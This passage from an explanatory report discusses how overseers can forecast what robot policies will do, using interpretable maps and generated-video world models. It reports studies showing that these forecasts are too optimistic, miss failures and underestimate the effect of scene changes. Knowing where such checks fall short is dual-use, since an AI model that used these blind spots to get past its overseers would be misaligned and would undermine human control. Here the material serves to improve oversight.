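Yau and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best for small problems that are easy to draw. The proof no longer holds for deep networks, because they start from random values, so the map could show the wrong intention. The researchers suggest predicting a few concepts that people recognise instead of every state, which would make the map much like a set of named successor features. They did not test whether seeing the maps helped people predict what the agent would do.

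### Trying out a policy in generated video

A video model can generate a video of what should happen when a robot carries out its planned movements, and an overseer can watch it before the robot moves. This is possible even in a kitchen, where a robot could reach too many states to map. The model receives the current camera images and the planned movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy then chooses its next movements based on those images, and the process repeats. Researchers call a model used in this way a world model.

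In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with Veo 2, a video generator that they trained further on robot recordings. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, both in generated video and on real hardware. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. Their experiments included more than 1,600 real trials in total.

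The forecasts ranked the policies accurately and correlated strongly with the real success rates, but they were consistently too low. Correlation only measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it can be high even when every forecast is too low. For example, forecasts of 20%, 30% and 40% for policies that really succeed 60%, 70% and 80% of the time have a correlation of 1. Such a model can help a developer pick the best policy, but an operator can't use it to predict how often that policy will fail.

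Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to change the first frame, adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, though some of that could be luck because there were only four kinds of change. The videos also showed a cause of failure, in which the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

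The model may be most useful for looking for accidents that would be dangerous to stage. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both behaviours occurred again when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props. These examples show that the model can find real hazards, but they don't show how many it misses.

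Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere in its videos while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was difficult to simulate, and Choromanski and colleagues describe generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an unsolved problem.

Several studies from October 2026 report closer agreement. *ProWorld* (2026) tested its model on 12 combinations of policy and task, some of which required more than half a minute of continuous operation, and found a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates. An earlier model, Ctrl-World, reached only 0.33. The line that best fits ProWorld's forecasts is

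predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would get a forecast of about 19%, so the model is too generous to the policies that most need to be stopped. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to its training, the forecast would have been 26%.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each with 90 real runs. However, the model received the sequence of actions for each run and only had to predict their effects. Those actions probably came from the real runs, in which case the robot had already carried them out and the predictions were not forecasts made before deployment.

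### Failures that look like successes

World models tend to be too optimistic, partly because they learn mostly from successful recordings. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline model showed the robot completing tasks after grasps that had actually failed. Further training on what happens when the robot's actions change reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

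Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of 484 simulated failures, a model trained further on the standard data predicted success for 80%. On a physical arm moving a cup, a similar model generated outcomes closer to success than failure for 27 of 30 failed attempts. Training on altered demonstrations whose outcomes the researchers had checked reduced the rate to between 30% and 43% in simulation, depending on the training run, and to 10 of 30 on the arm.

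A model can also become less optimistic by predicting failure for everything. In the experiment with 484 failures, the best of the retrained models wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On another set of longer tasks, the models predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but they also predicted failure for about 99% of the successes. An overseer therefore needs to know both error rates before relying on the forecasts.

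A model can predict the success rate correctly without predicting the failure correctly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. For each task, it measured the correlation between a model's success rates for five policies and the simulator's. The best model averaged 0.597, whereas repeating the simulations gave 0.942. This is a harder test than comparing policies by their overall success rates, which may partly explain why the other studies report higher figures.

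The same model barely predicted the stage at which different policies would fail, with a correlation of 0.052. In a task that required the robot to arrange blocks by size, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulated runs and while placing it in 16%. Another world model predicted 6% and 46%, which would have led a developer who trusted it to work on placing the block instead of grasping it.

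Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They chose 60 such changes and had each model predict the effect. The models underestimated it in 95.2% of their predictions. In the clearest example, turning a bottle by a further 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.
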